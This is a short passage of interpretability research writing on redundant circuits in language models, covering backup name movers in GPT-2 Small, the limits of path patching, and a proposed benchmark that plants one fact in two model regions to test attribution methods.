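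The best-known natural example of redundancy is the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small, which has backup name movers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that different search methods and metrics each recovered a different incomplete set of the circuit's attention heads. It also repeats a warning that path patching, which Guo and colleagues used on CounterFact, can make a small circuit appear to explain the whole effect even when it omits some redundant components.

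Researchers could build a suitable benchmark by extending the planted-fact experiments. They would train a fact into one region of the model, then switch that region off while training the same fact into a second. If the first region stayed on, the model would already answer correctly, and training would change the second region little. Researchers could then confirm that each region is sufficient alone and check whether an attribution method finds both.
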